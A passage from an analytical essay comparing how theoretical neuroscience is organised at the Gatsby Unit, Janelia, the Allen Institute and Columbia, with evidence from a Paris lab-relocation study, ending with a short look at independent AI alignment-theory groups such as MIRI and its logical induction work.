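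The scheme works only if cells whose broad spikes fall during the pulse inhibit output cells that the pulse excites, and cells whose broad spikes rise inhibit output cells that the pulse suppresses. Muller and colleagues concluded that the lobe is connected this way. The model explains how the recordings fit together, but the recordings alone had already contradicted the older proposal about prey.

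Abbott and Sawtell both advised Salomon Muller, the first author, as a doctoral student, according to Zuckerman Institute's *Mathematics and Neuroscience Merge to Shed Light on Learning*. He stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher with both. In September 2026 the two laboratories and their collaborators published a wiring map of the same part of the brain. Zuckerman Institute's *Electric Fish Keep From Blinding Themselves With These Brain Cells* reports that the lobe always pairs cells that learn quickly with cells that learn slowly. The fast cells also respond to random noise, while the slow ones keep the prediction stable. NIH grants supported Sawtell's part of the work, and Gatsby money supported Abbott's.

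The partnership also produced *Generalization of learned responses in the mormyrid electrosensory lobe* (Dempsey, Abbott and Sawtell, 2019), which showed that a prediction learned at one rate of pulses still works at others. André Longtin, an outside physicist at the University of Ottawa, discussed the biology in a commentary, *Learning to generalize* (2019). Neither the result nor the commentary shows that the scientists needed to share a building, and Sahani worked productively with a laboratory in California from London. The stronger evidence for Columbia's arrangement is that one theorist and one experimenter have kept returning to the same circuit for at least seven years, with a student who learned both theory and experiment.

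Some of the centre's best-known work needed no experimental partner. Columbia Magazine's *20 Years of Modeling the Brain* mentions a model of how synapses could absorb new memories without losing old ones, by Abbott and another theorist, Stefano Fusi. It also mentions Fusi's work with Daniel Salzman, a professor of neuroscience and psychiatry, on predicting whether a brain has learned something new. When the centre opened, even Eric Kandel, who had won a Nobel Prize for his research on memory, did not understand what the theorists were for. Abbott remembers that after about a month Kandel came to his office and told him, "You create ideas." By then the Swartz Foundation had agreed to pay for a postdoc to work with Abbott and Kandel on the molecules that strengthen synapses, a subject with many experiments and almost no theory.

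### The Gatsby Unit changes its neighbours

When the Gatsby Unit moved into the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's building, it kept its own director, core funding and doctoral programme, and it still runs a scheme for visiting researchers. The main change was who sat nearby, though the unit also came to share some posts with the centre.

The move is an imperfect test of how much location matters. Much else stayed the same, and one could count the papers that the unit's theorists wrote with experimenters before and after 2015. But the charity also helped to set up the experimental centre around them, so any increase in joint papers could have come from UCL gaining experimenters with suitable questions, wherever they sat. The unit had also worked with Dolan's group long before it moved, so shared premises cannot have been essential to collaboration.

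The researchers whose outlook is closest to the unit's may still be abroad. The Gatsby charity pays for links between the unit, the Columbia centre and a theory programme at the Hebrew University in Israel, so theorists in all three places have colleagues to talk to outside their own buildings.

### One task in 22 laboratories

The IBL is part of the Simons Collaboration on the Global Brain, which ran from 2014 to 2025 and supported more than 100 investigators. In 2017, 22 laboratories agreed to map activity across the whole mouse brain while the animals performed one task. Sharing a task makes the laboratories' recordings comparable. If one laboratory recorded from a visual area in mice watching films and another from a movement area in mice pressing levers, nobody could tell whether a difference came from the area or the task.

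The Allen Institute's Observatory achieved the same uniformity with one employer and one set of instruments. The IBL had to achieve it across many laboratories, each with its own leader. The Simons Foundation's *Why We Need Computation to Understand the Brain* describes a team of 12 engineers who built tools to store and analyse the data. That is about one engineer for every two laboratories. The resulting map, finished in 2023, covers 300,000 neurons, according to the foundation, and anyone can use the data.

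A theorist in such a consortium can argue about the task before the recordings start. Once they start, the agreement that makes the data comparable also makes the task hard to change, much as the Observatory's fixed set of pictures was hard to change. The IBL's computational neuroscientists have also used the data to develop analysis methods. The foundation expects these methods to be useful more widely, but it paid for the work and gives no figures for how many other laboratories have adopted them.

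The Simons programme also supported much smaller partnerships. Byron Yu of Carnegie Mellon University, who developed Gaussian-process factor analysis with Sahani and Shenoy, has studied how brain areas cooperate in vision for more than ten years. He does the statistics, Adam Kohn in New York leads the experiments and Christian Machens of the Champalimaud Foundation leads the modelling. They have divided the work by skill, as Janelia might, but each remains at his own institution.

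Abbott, an investigator in the Simons programme from the beginning, credits it with speeding up the change from studying single neurons to studying whole populations, though new probes that record from hundreds of neurons at once encouraged the change too. He had also worked at a Sloan-Swartz centre, co-founded the Columbia centre and advised the Allen Institute. The mixed arrangements therefore drew on some of the same people, so their successes are not independent evidence for mixing the designs.

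Laura Driscoll's experience is closer to Kennedy's. A Simons fellowship supported her while she studied how an artificial network trained on several tasks reuses patterns of activity across them. She says few other funders would pay for simulations of artificial networks. She is now a scientist at the Allen Institute for Neural Dynamics.

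## Does the design explain the difference in output?

The Gatsby Unit's theorists are best known for general methods and theories, while Janelia's mostly explained circuits that their colleagues were recording. This difference could come from the design, as supporters of each design would expect, or from theorists' choice of where to work, since one who likes general problems may prefer a standalone group. The design explains the difference only if it changed what the theorists did.

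### The case for leaving theorists alone

Bialek, a physicist at Princeton University, argues in *Perspectives on theory at the interface of physics and biology* (2015) that a collection of separate models for separate systems is not theoretical physics. He wants principles that hold across organisms. Menon and Sinha, in *Broken Symmetries, Information and Emergence* (2025), also distinguish theoretical biology from attempts to reproduce experiments on a computer. An institute that studies mice has less reason to pay for work on general principles, since much of the benefit would go to people who study other organisms.

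In *Theoretical Neuroscience Rising* (2008), Larry Abbott, who co-founded the Columbia centre, gives an example that needs almost no data. It starts from the fact that a neuron cannot fire a negative number of spikes. Suppose, for illustration, that a cell has 10,000 inputs, each of which sends one spike on average in a short period and varies by about one spike from event to event. The average total is 10,000 spikes. If the inputs vary independently, their variances add up, so the total varies by only √10,000, or 100. The cell can distinguish events only by that variation, which is 1% of the average total. With N inputs, the fraction is 1/√N. Abbott uses this problem to connect research on neurons that fire together, codes in which few neurons are active, and inhibition that cancels the average, none of which is specific to one animal or brain area.

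Abbott's earlier work on ion channels, the proteins that let current through a neuron's membrane, began with a similar step back from particular cells. For more than 30 years, modellers had fitted versions of the Hodgkin-Huxley equations to one neuron after another. Bialek describes a simulated crab neuron with seven types of channel, in which a change of 10–20% in the number of one type takes the cell through three different patterns of firing. Abbott and his colleagues asked what range of neurons one could build from such parts, and how a real neuron avoids drifting from one pattern to another. They proposed that it monitors its own calcium, which rises when it fires. In a simplified version, the number n of an excitatory channel changes by

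dn/dt = k(C_target − C)

where C is the calcium level and k sets the speed. If the cell fires too much, C goes above the target and the cell removes channels. Experimenters then put a neuron in a dish with abnormal salt concentrations, which made it fire wildly. A day later it was firing normally again.

The obvious objection to standalone theory groups is that they may not notice a bad assumption. In 1985 Daniel Amit and two colleagues analysed the Hopfield network with mathematics from the physics of disordered magnets, and Abbott recalls that the beauty of the calculation drew many physicists into neuroscience. The early work on such networks let synapses grow stronger without limit. In 1994 Amit and Stefano Fusi showed that if a network has to keep storing new memories, as an animal does, a limit on the strength of its synapses drastically cuts how much it can remember. A physiologist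 working alongside the theorists in 1985 could have told them that real synapses have a maximum strength, but only mathematics could show the consequences, and Amit himself helped work them out.

General theories can also take a long time to reach the laboratory. In 1907 the physicist Lord Rayleigh reasoned that the head cannot block a low-pitched sound, because the wavelength is longer than the head is wide. A listener would therefore have to locate the sound by the difference in when it reaches each ear. His own experiments confirmed that people can hear this difference. According to Bialek, more than 50 years passed before anyone recorded from a neuron that compares the arrival times. By comparison, even the Gatsby Unit's unusually patient funder reviews it every five years.

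### When other people's data fill the day

Theorists in experimental institutes instead risk spending all their time on their colleagues' recordings. Churchland and Abbott (2016) argue in *Conceptual and technical advances define a key moment for theoretical neuroscience* that better ways to measure and manipulate neurons require new models and analyses. A theorist who supplies them is useful, but the experimenter has usually already chosen the question.

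In the 2015 essay *Theory in Biology*, Phillips, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, distinguishes two uses of theory by where they appear in a paper. "Figure 7" theory comes at the end, after the experiments are over, and scientists consider the work a success if the model fits. "Figure 1" theory comes first and determines which experiments they do. Phillips thinks biologists have missed chances to use Figure 1 theory. Embedded theorists do both. At Janelia, the model of how place cells learn in one lap was closer to Figure 7, and Inagaki's test of competing theories of memory was closer to Figure 1.

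Abbott defends explanations of known facts, which he calls "postdictions", and considers it "a distortion of history" to make prediction the ultimate test. General relativity, for instance, explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers already knew about. Phillips concedes the historical point, citing the historian Stephen Brush, who found that physicists accepted both relativity and quantum mechanics mainly because they explained known effects. Abbott's own test is whether an explanation extends to other systems and offers a new way of thinking. By that standard, a model made after an experiment is fine as long as it explains more than that experiment.

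A theorist can also find a new question in somebody else's old data. Phillips describes an experiment on a protein that switches off a bacterial gene by binding to two places on the DNA and bending the stretch between them into a loop. The experimenters varied the distance between the two places and found that the protein worked best at 70.5 base pairs. This result needs an explanation because such a short piece of DNA should be hard to bend, but someone has to work out how stiff DNA is to notice the problem.

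### The case for putting theorists beside experimenters

Levenstein and colleagues argue that neuroscientists will need close interaction between theory and experiment to make full use of their new instruments. This interaction also lets theorists drop wrong ideas sooner. Abbott describes theorists as a filter, because they can invent and reject models much faster than laboratories can test them. Theorists can use mathematics to reject models that contradict themselves, but a consistent model can still be wrong, so somebody has to check it against data.

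The search for the genetic code shows what can happen when theorists have too little data. After James Watson and Francis Crick proposed the structure of DNA in 1953, theorists spent about a decade inventing codes by which it might specify proteins. Bialek says that many of these schemes were mathematically interesting and none was right. Experimenters eventually found the code, but they were looking for one because of a theory. In 1958 Crick proposed that the sequence of bases in DNA carries the genetic information, and admitted that he had almost no direct evidence. As far as Bialek knows, everyone who discovered the key features of the code designed their experiments with Crick's ideas in mind. Crick was close to being an embedded theorist, since he and Watson worked in a Cambridge unit that studied the structure of biological molecules.

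Working beside experimenters should also make it easier to design an experiment around a theory. A good example concerns how the brain holds the eyes still. The inner ear reports only how the head is moving, so the brain has to add up these signals to work out where the eyes should point. It can hold the result for up to about a minute, far longer than a single neuron usually could. Theorists explained this with a continuous attractor. If E is the angle of the eye from the centre, a simple equation for its drift is

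dE/dt = −E/T

A perfect attractor has an infinite T, so the eye stays wherever it is. Few networks behave like this by chance. Theorists therefore suggested that the brain keeps adjusting the network, using the slip of the visual scene across the retina as its error signal.

David Tank and colleagues tested the idea by building what Bialek calls a planetarium for goldfish. They tracked each fish's eyes and moved the surrounding scene in proportion, which gave the brain a false error signal. Before this training, T was about 20 seconds, so an eye turned 10° from the centre would still be at 7.8° after five seconds. After training that should make the network leak, T was between one and five seconds. With a T of two seconds, the eye would be at 0.8° after five seconds. The opposite training made the eyes drift away from the centre. This was a demanding test because the theory had to predict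 both effects correctly.

However, the goldfish experiment does not show that theorists and experimenters need the same employer. Tank did both theory and experiment, and Abbott cites a model of eye-position memory that Tank co-wrote in 2000. Bialek's career shows that a theorist can look for general principles and still spend a lot of time with experimenters. He and the experimenter Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck found that neurons in a fly's brain estimate motion with a precision within a factor of two of the physical limit. He has also worked with other experimenters on fruit-fly embryos, the retina and flocks of starlings.

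A host institute's largest project can also narrow what its theorists think about. In 2008, when neuroscientists were planning to map connectomes, Abbott warned that they might be asking the wrong questions. He argued that a complete wiring diagram of an artificial network is unlikely to reveal what task the network performs, and that even someone who knows the task probably won't be able to work out how the network does it. A theorist whose job does not depend on the map can say this more easily. But theorists inside Janelia later showed that the problem was less hopeless than it sounded. Lappalainen and colleagues combined a fly's wiring with a task and correctly predicted the responses of many of its cells. Part of Abbott's warning still stands, because they predicted the cells' activity better than they explained the computation.

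### When Paris moved its laboratories

These arguments don't show how much location changes what scientists do. Scientists who want to work together often arrange to sit together, so a high rate of collaboration between neighbours is weak evidence that sitting together causes it. A better test would use cases where someone else decided where the scientists sat.

Asbestos removal forced laboratories to move at Jussieu, a science campus in Paris. France banned asbestos from public buildings after a 1996 report on its cancer risk, and a separate public body took charge of removing it from the campus. The laboratories moved in five waves between 1997 and 2014, often at short notice and with little say in where they went. Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, traced the effects through 39,527 publications from 1980 to 2010. Over that time, the moves brought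 383 pairs of laboratories into the same building and separated 248.

Catalini compared each pair with itself before and after a move, and allowed for changes across the campus over the same years:

Yᵢⱼₜ = γᵢⱼ + δₜ + β · Togetherᵢⱼₜ + error

Y is 1 if laboratories i and j published together in year t and 0 otherwise. The term γ covers anything constant about a pair, such as a long friendship, and δ covers anything that affected all pairs that year. "Together" is 1 once a move has put the pair in the same building. If the rate of joint publication rose from 0.5% to 2.2% in pairs that moved into the same building and from 0.4% to 0.6% in the rest (invented figures), the effect β would be 1.7 minus 0.2, or 1.5 percentage points.

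The actual estimate was an increase of 1.46 percentage points, which Catalini describes as 3.5 times. About 4 in every 1,000 pairs published together in a given year, and the increase would raise that to about 19. If all 383 pairs had shared a building in the same year, five or six more of them would have published together that year.

The table gives Catalini's estimates for different kinds of pair, with ranges based on his standard errors. He classed pairs as similar or different by the keywords on their papers from before the moves.

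| Pairs of laboratories | Change in the yearly chance of a joint paper | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, after moving together | +1.5 points | +0.4 to +2.5 |
| All pairs, after separation | +1.0 | −0.7 to +2.8 |
| Similar topics, after moving together | +0.6 | −1.9 to +3.0 |
| Different topics, after moving together | +1.8 | 0.0 to +3.6 |
| Similar topics, after separation | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
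| Different topics, after separation | +2.4 | −1.2 to +6.1 |

Catalini concludes that sharing a building mainly helps scientists find partners they would not have met otherwise. This would explain why separation had no clear effect, since people who already know each other can keep working together from a distance. It might also explain why the increase looks larger for laboratories with different topics. That would be encouraging for theorists and experimenters, who often read different journals. But the ranges are wide, and the difference between the two kinds of pair could easily be due to chance.

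Joint papers did not increase until at least two years after a move. A Theory Fellow's post at Janelia lasts three years, so it could end soon after such collaborations begin to produce papers.

Among pairs that published together, sharing a building also led to more papers in the most-cited quarter, and separation led to fewer. Old partners could therefore keep publishing from different buildings, but they would probably produce fewer highly cited papers.

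Supporters of independence can also find evidence at Jussieu. Five or more years after becoming neighbours, laboratories were 20% more similar in the publications they cited, even excluding their joint papers, while separated laboratories became less similar. The economist Robert Solow once said that having an office near Paul Samuelson's had turned him from statistics towards economics. This influence is a benefit for an institute that wants its theorists to care about its experiments, but it may be a drawback for a funder who wants ideas that experimenters would not have had.

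Working with new neighbours may also leave less time for other people. While laboratories were moving, they did a larger share of their work within the campus with other laboratories in the same building. The share they did with laboratories elsewhere on the campus fell by more than twice as much, so the total share done with other laboratories fell. Catalini suspects that the moves gave many of them less suitable neighbours than they would have chosen.

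The moves at Jussieu were not randomly assigned, and an influential laboratory might have arranged a better place. However, joint publications did not rise before the moves, as one would expect if future partners had arranged to be placed together. The bigger difficulty in applying the result to theorists is that the moves changed only where people sat. The same employers still paid them, and they still chose their own problems and controlled their own data. Jussieu therefore tests only one of the five features that separate a standalone group from an embedded theorist.

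That feature might give each Janelia laboratory roughly 0.6 more partners a year. Janelia had 41 laboratories in 2019, so each had 40 possible partners there, and at the Jussieu rate the chance of collaborating with each one rises by about 1.46 percentage points a year. The true figure could be higher, because Janelia recruits people who want to collaborate.

### Ninety minutes in the same room

In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, an experiment at Harvard, Boudreau and colleagues (2017) did assign scientists to rooms at random. The scientists were potential grant applicants attending a 90-minute session to share information. Catalini reports that being in the same room made two scientists 75% more likely to apply for a grant together.

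Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than Jussieu that meeting causes collaboration. But a 75% increase can be very small in absolute terms, and Catalini does not give the baseline. If two pairs in 1,000 would have applied together anyway (an invented figure), the sessions would raise that to 3.5. The outcome measured was joint applications, so the result does not show whether the scientists went on to discover anything.

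If the main obstacle is that theorists and experimenters don't know each other, a funder can arrange meetings at low cost without relocating anyone. The Sloan-Swartz programme did something similar every summer, although mainly for theorists.

### A discovery from the year before

Neither experiment says how much the Gatsby Unit, Janelia or the Allen Institute owes to its design, and comparing the three directly doesn't help much. One of the best-known papers by a Gatsby founder shows why. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague published *A neural substrate of prediction and reward*, which explained the activity of neurons that release dopamine. Many scientists had associated dopamine with reward itself. The three proposed that these neurons report the difference between the reward an animal expects and the reward it gets:

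prediction error = r + V_next − V_now

Here r is the reward at this moment, V_now is the future reward the animal expected just before it, and V_next is what it expects from then on. If a monkey gets a drop of juice worth 1 without warning, it expected nothing before and expects nothing more, so the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 and the neurons fire strongly. If a light always comes before the juice, the monkey learns to expect juice when it sees the light. The light then raises the expectation from 0 to 1, so the error is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 and the neurons fire at the light. When the juice comes, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 and the neurons do not react. If the juice fails to come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 and they fire less than usual. Schultz had seen all three patterns in monkeys.

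The paper predates the Gatsby Unit, which opened in 1998, but it looks like an ideal product of an independent theory unit. It uses a general idea from the mathematics of learning to explain puzzling recordings and gives scientists a way to think about other animals. If the unit had opened two years earlier with the same founders, the same paper would probably count among its successes. Dayan's later work there on habits used the same branch of mathematics. The unit may have helped him do it, or it may have hired someone who would have done it anywhere. The same uncertainty applies to Columbia, where Abbott co-founded the theory centre more than a decade after his work on ion channels.

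The Gatsby Unit's founding gift was also worth far less each year than the annual budget of Janelia or the Allen Institute. The institutes worked in different periods too, and Janelia's theorists could use a fly connectome that did not exist when Daw, Niv and Dayan published their theory of habits in 2005. Their aims also differed, and included studying machine learning at the Gatsby Unit, building tools at Janelia and producing public surveys at the Allen Institute. With only three institutes to compare, any of these differences could explain a gap in output that looks like the result of design.

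Even deciding which institute did best would be difficult. Levenstein and colleagues note that neuroscientists still disagree about how to evaluate theories, and that experiments rarely, if ever, test one decisively. They list accuracy, simplicity and generality among the possible standards. A detailed model of one circuit might be more accurate and a theory like the dopamine one more general, so which design looks better could depend on the standard used.

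None of the evidence here follows similar theorists in both designs and counts the same outputs for each. Abbott, Phillips and Bialek argue from examples, Catalini does not separate theorists from other scientists, and the Gatsby charity and Janelia's directors praise their own arrangements without comparing the two. The Paris and Harvard results make it likely that proximity leads to some extra collaboration and, over several years, shifts people's interests towards those of their neighbours, but they cannot show that it leads to better theories.

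A funder could run a proper trial by randomly assigning similar young theorists to fellowships in either theory groups or experimental laboratories. Suppose 30% of theorists in one design and 45% in the other would make a prediction that someone later tests. The funder would need about 160 theorists in each design to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. By Abbott's count, the Sloan-Swartz programme helped almost 80 researchers from other fields into faculty posts in neuroscience in its first 14 years, or nearly six a year. At that rate, recruiting the 320 theorists would take more than 50 years.

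## What happens to theorists when the host or the funder changes course?

A 50-year trial would need hosts and funders to keep to one plan for that long. In June 2026 Janelia dropped a plan it had announced only seven years earlier. McMurray (2026) reported in *Janelia sunsets rodent work, launches transparent fish project* that the campus would close two research programmes, phase out its rodent work and turn to a transparent fish called Danionella.

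### Janelia turns to a transparent fish

Danionella has see-through skin and no top to its skull, so researchers can see straight into an adult's brain with a microscope. Zebrafish, which many laboratories use for the same reason, are clear only as larvae. According to NPR's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?*, Janelia's scientists can already monitor many neurons at once in larval zebrafish, which have about 80,000 neurons. An adult Danionella has about 650,000, and Janelia wants to record from all of them while the fish swims freely, and to map every connection in its brain. It expects the number of its scientists working on the fish to grow from about 10 to 100 or more.

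The second new project is an AI tool that would suggest hypotheses, help design experiments and interpret the results. Janelia's leaders argue that they need it because of the amount of data. If a microscope measured the brightness of each neuron in one fish five times a second (an invented rate), an hour of recording would produce 11.7 billion numbers.

Gerald Rubin, now Janelia's head of biology, calls the fish a risky bet. *Why a brain research lab is switching from fruit flies* (Hamilton, 2026) reports that he thinks the project may fail even with help from AI. Erin O'Shea, HHMI's president, told NPR she would be ecstatic if the researchers understood one complex behaviour in ten years, such as how the fish form schools.

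Janelia will close two programmes, Mechanistic Cognitive Neuroscience, which started in 2019, and 4D Cellular Physiology, which started in 2022. It had planned to fund each for 15 years. Six to eight rodent laboratories have to leave. They have about three years to finish their projects and find new posts, and each will get an extra $1 million for the move. Janelia offered other laboratories the chance to adapt their research to the new projects.

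Rubin told McMurray that the investigators in both programmes were "first-rate" but that their work would have happened without Janelia. This is the "deletion test" that he and O'Shea proposed in 2019. But they also wrote then that nobody can tell at the time when an area stops needing Janelia, and gave this as a reason for fixing a 15-year term in advance. In 2026 the leadership made that judgement anyway, after seven years of one programme and four of the other. The 2019 review offers some support for stopping early, since it says that Janelia should perhaps abandon a field if it cannot break through the barriers in a reasonable time. But Rubin's complaint about the two programmes was that other institutions could do the same work.

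Two scientists who have to leave told McMurray anonymously that they felt betrayed. One, a group leader in the cognitive programme, said that "all promises of long-term stability have been broken" and that four or five years was enough time to set up the experiments but not to turn them into papers that other employers could judge. Janelia had also barred its group leaders from applying for outside grants, so they have no record of winning them. The extra $1 million does not solve these problems. In 2019 Rubin and O'Shea had promised about $1.5 million over two years to junior leaders who failed their ten-year review, but those leaders would have had ten years to publish.

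Scientists elsewhere disagreed about the decision. Nick Steinmetz of the University of Washington questioned spending so much on a "niche topic of uncertain value" when research money is scarce. Kenneth Miller, the theorist who co-founded Columbia's centre, thought Janelia had probably picked the right animal for learning how a nervous system produces behaviour, though he had not heard of Danionella before. Philippe Mourrain of Stanford University also approved and said neuroscientists study the mouse too much, but he works on Danionella himself.

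Janelia's own record shows that changing course early can mean missing results that take much longer to arrive. In September 2026 its scientists and their partners published a wiring diagram of the fruit fly's whole central nervous system, with more than 166,000 neurons. According to Libertad Digital's *Recrean el mapa de las 166.000 neuronas de la mosca* (2026), many experts thought in 2008 that the goal verged on madness. The work took nearly two decades, longer than the 15-year term and more than twice as long as the cognitive programme had lasted when Janelia announced its closure. If the campus had judged the fly map after seven years, even the partial map of 25,000 neurons, published in 2020, would not yet have come out.

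### What the change means for computation and theory

Rubin and O'Shea had exempted computation and theory from the 15-year timetable, and McMurray reports no closures in that area. Janelia was advertising for more group leaders in the field in October 2025, and in August 2026 it still listed ten computation and theory laboratories.

The exemption protects the theorists' posts but not the experiments they depend on. Janelia's *About Us* describes the cognitive programme as a place where toolmakers, biologists and theorists work together. Closing the programme will take away some of the theorists' partners, and theorists who study mice will have fewer mouse experiments nearby.

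This matters more to some laboratories than to others. Kristin Branson, Jan Funke and Stephan Saalfeld run groups that develop image analysis software, and a campus that wants to film whole brains will need more of it. Sandro Romani's group models the hippocampus and cortex, and Marius Pachitariu's and Carsen Stringer's groups analyse large recordings from the cortex. Fish have no cortex like a mouse's, so these three groups will find it harder to ask for new recordings, though they can still use ones made elsewhere.

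Sue Ann Koay's laboratory is the most exposed, because its own experiments use mice in virtual reality. McMurray does not name the six to eight laboratories that must leave, so it is not clear whether hers is one of them. A January 2026 version of Janelia's page about its AI work includes eight of the ten computation and theory laboratories. It leaves out Koay's and the Sgro laboratory, which studies how groups of cells work together. Both describe experiments as part of their own research. The page is older than the June announcement and does not cover any laboratory's future, but it suggests which theorists would have to change most if AI became the centre of computational work on the campus.

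The six Theory Fellows hold three-year posts, so even one who started in June 2026 would finish around when the last rodent laboratories leave. Later fellows would join a campus where the laboratories study other animals.

Theorists can take some of their results with them. The proof by Noorman and colleagues about small compass rings does not depend on the animal. The method that Lappalainen and colleagues used to simulate the fly's vision could work for a fish too, given a wiring map, a list of cell types and a task for the circuit to perform. Janelia plans to make the map, and staying with a school might serve as the task. But Lappalainen and colleagues could check their simulation against many published studies of fly neurons. There is much less to check a simulated fish against, because the Danionella species that most laboratories use was identified only in 2021.

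Romani's work on place cells will lose more, because anyone who wants to look for the model's two slow signals in rodents will soon have to do it somewhere else. The partnerships may still continue at a distance, as Catalini's findings from Paris suggest.

Job advertisements also indicate which skills carry over. Janelia's *Postdoctoral Scientist* advertises a post in a laboratory that studies social behaviour in Danionella. The laboratory wants skills in computer vision and machine learning and experience with virtual reality, all of which a candidate could have gained by working on mice or flies. It also requires experimental work with custom-built equipment, so a theorist who has only worked with equations would not qualify.

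The AI tool could change theorists' work more than the fish does, because it would help with tasks Janelia had given to theorists. Nelson Spruston, Janelia's executive director, says the aim is to find out whether AI can "sharpen the thinking of human scientists".

### The Allen Institute reorganises on schedule

The Allen Institute also changed direction, but near the end of a ten-year plan. The Allen Institute (2020) announced that its brain-science division, which had more than 300 staff, would now study only types of brain cell and the connections between them, in a new 16-year phase. MindScope, the programme that studied vision and ran the Observatory, would leave the division and continue separately under Christof Koch. A new division for neural computation would open in 2022.

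Koch had spent eight years building instruments and procedures, and planned to spend the next five using them to learn how the mouse cortex processes what the animal sees. The institute's vision researchers therefore had time to use their recordings. The departing group leader at Janelia says that researchers in the cognitive programme there did not have that time.

The institute hired Karel Svoboda from Janelia to lead the new division. At Janelia, Svoboda had worked with Inagaki on how mice remember a decision. Embedded theorists can therefore lose a collaborator even when their host doesn't change its plans.

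The announcement gave the leaders and goals of the cell-types and vision programmes but did not mention the modelling team. Some of the institute's theorists joined the new division. By 2025 Herrera, Liu and colleagues were modelling the institute's newer cell-type data, so the modelling had moved towards the subject the brain-science division kept.

The modelling survived partly because Billeh and colleagues had released their model, so people outside the Seattle institute could use it. It also helped that the institute could accept government grants for later work, whereas Janelia's rules forbid such grants.

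In June 2026 the institute began another large programme, to develop genetic treatments for Alzheimer's, Huntington's and other brain diseases. Texas Public Radio's *We finally know enough about how the brain breaks* (2026) reports a budget of $400 million, with half from the institute, a quarter from the Bezos family and the rest from sources including the National Institutes of Health and Amazon Web Services. The programme has less to do with theory than the Observatory did. A single faulty gene causes Huntington's disease, one of the first targets, and scientists can try to switch off that gene without a theory of how the cortex computes.

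### When the money runs out

If the host changes course, an embedded theorist can lose the animals, instruments and colleagues that the data comes from but keep a salary. A standalone group has no animals to lose, but if its only funder leaves, everyone in it may need a new job. At Janelia the same organisation is both host and funder, so a theorist there could lose the source of data and the salary at once.

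When the Sloan Foundation wanted to move on, the Swartz Foundation took over the Sloan-Swartz fellowships. It ended them in 2025 for lack of money. The host laboratories still had their animals and data, but they could no longer hire a physicist without using an experimental grant. The people hurt most are probably young physicists and mathematicians who have not yet entered the field. Former fellows who had become professors kept their jobs because universities paid their salaries.

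The Neurosciences Institute, which the Nobel laureate Gerald Edelman founded in 1981, tried to combine the two designs by adding experiments to its theory programme in 1993. It contracted in 2012. The experiments gave its theorists ready access to data, but they also made the institute more expensive to run, because laboratories need animals, equipment and technicians every year, whether or not a new donor appears. A theory group that loses half its money can keep half its theorists working, but a laboratory with the same loss may not be able to run its experiments at all.

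Some of the theory developed at the institute stayed in use after the institute's best years. In 2003 Eugene Izhikevich, who then worked there, published two short equations that reproduce the firing patterns of many kinds of neuron. Modellers elsewhere still use them, and need only a computer to do so.

A theory group is also much cheaper to rescue than a whole research campus. The Gatsby Unit's founding gift was £1 million a year, while Janelia's annual operating budget is $130 million, according to a Janelia flyer. Many foundations could replace the Gatsby gift, but very few could fund Janelia.

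### One charity since 1998

The Gatsby Charitable Foundation has kept funding the Gatsby Unit since its initial commitment ended, so the unit has not needed a rescue. The unit passed its fourth five-yearly review in 2021, so the fifth should be in 2026.

Four renewals in a row are weaker evidence of secure funding than they look. If the charity had a 90% chance of renewing the grant each time, the unit had a 66% chance of winning all four renewals. If the chance was 70% each time, it still had a 24% chance. A funder therefore can't infer from the unit's survival how likely a similar group would be to last 28 years, especially since groups that lost their funding early are easy to forget.

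A second funder would reduce the risk of closure but make smaller losses more common. Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of leaving in any five-year period, independently of the other. A group with one funder then has a 10% chance of losing everything, while a group with two equal funders has a 1% chance of losing everything and an 18% chance of losing half its budget. The second group is safer if it can manage on half for a while, which is easier for theorists than for experimentalists who keep animals.

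Columbia's theory centre is closer to the second case, because it has government grants as well as charitable money. But it too relies on the Gatsby charity. If the charity stopped funding neuroscience, theorists in London, in New York and at the Hebrew University would lose funding, and so would the experimental centre around the Gatsby Unit.

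## What have independent alignment-theory organisations produced?

Alignment theorists depend less on other people's laboratories than theoretical neuroscientists do. A theorist with an idea about artificial neural networks can train a small one on a rented computer and test the idea the same week. At least four organisations outside the AI companies have been built around alignment theory: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Timaeus, Simplex and the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They differ considerably in how much they have tested their theories on trained networks.

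### Betting on the digits of π

MIRI, the oldest of the four, worked for years on how an ideal reasoner should think. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published its best-known result, *Logical Induction*. The paper addresses a gap in ordinary probability theory, which assumes that a reasoner already knows every consequence of its beliefs. For example, the trillionth digit of π either is a 7 or isn't, so the theory allows only a probability of 0 or 1 that it is a 7, even though someone who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly say 10%.

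Garrabrant and his colleagues used an imaginary market to define sensible probabilities for mathematical claims. Traders buy and sell shares in the claims, and a share pays 1 if its claim turns out to be true. A share's price is the market's probability for the claim. Each trader is a computer program that has to run reasonably fast. The prices count as rational if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

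Suppose the market keeps trading shares in new claims that some distant digit of π is a 7, at a price of 0.20. A trader who sells one share of each collects 0.20 every time and pays out 1 about one time in ten, for an average gain of 0.10 per claim. After 1,000 claims, the trader has gained about 100. To stop this, the market has to lower the price to about 0.10 and keep it there unless somebody finds a fast way to predict the digits.

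The team proved that an algorithm can meet this standard, but their algorithm is far too slow for practical use. The result describes an ideal, much like the "why" models of Levenstein and colleagues. The team needed only a proof to establish it, not a trained network, and the theorem does not predict what a trained network will do.

MIRI later scaled back its alignment research while it rethought its strategy (MIRI, 2024), and in January 2024 it judged that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. MIRI (2025) argues that the AI companies are racing to build superintelligence, that the default result would be lethal and that stopping the race will take international coordination. MIRI now has communications and governance teams working towards such coordination, though it still supports a small amount of in-house technical alignment research.

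In December 2025 MIRI tried to raise $6 million. It reports $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching funds. In *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), MIRI also reports larger gifts and thanks about 50 people who gave roughly $5,000 or more. Janelia's cognitive neuroscientists lost their programme because the campus leadership changed its mind, whereas MIRI itself gave up on the theory it had championed.

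### Measuring how simple a solution is

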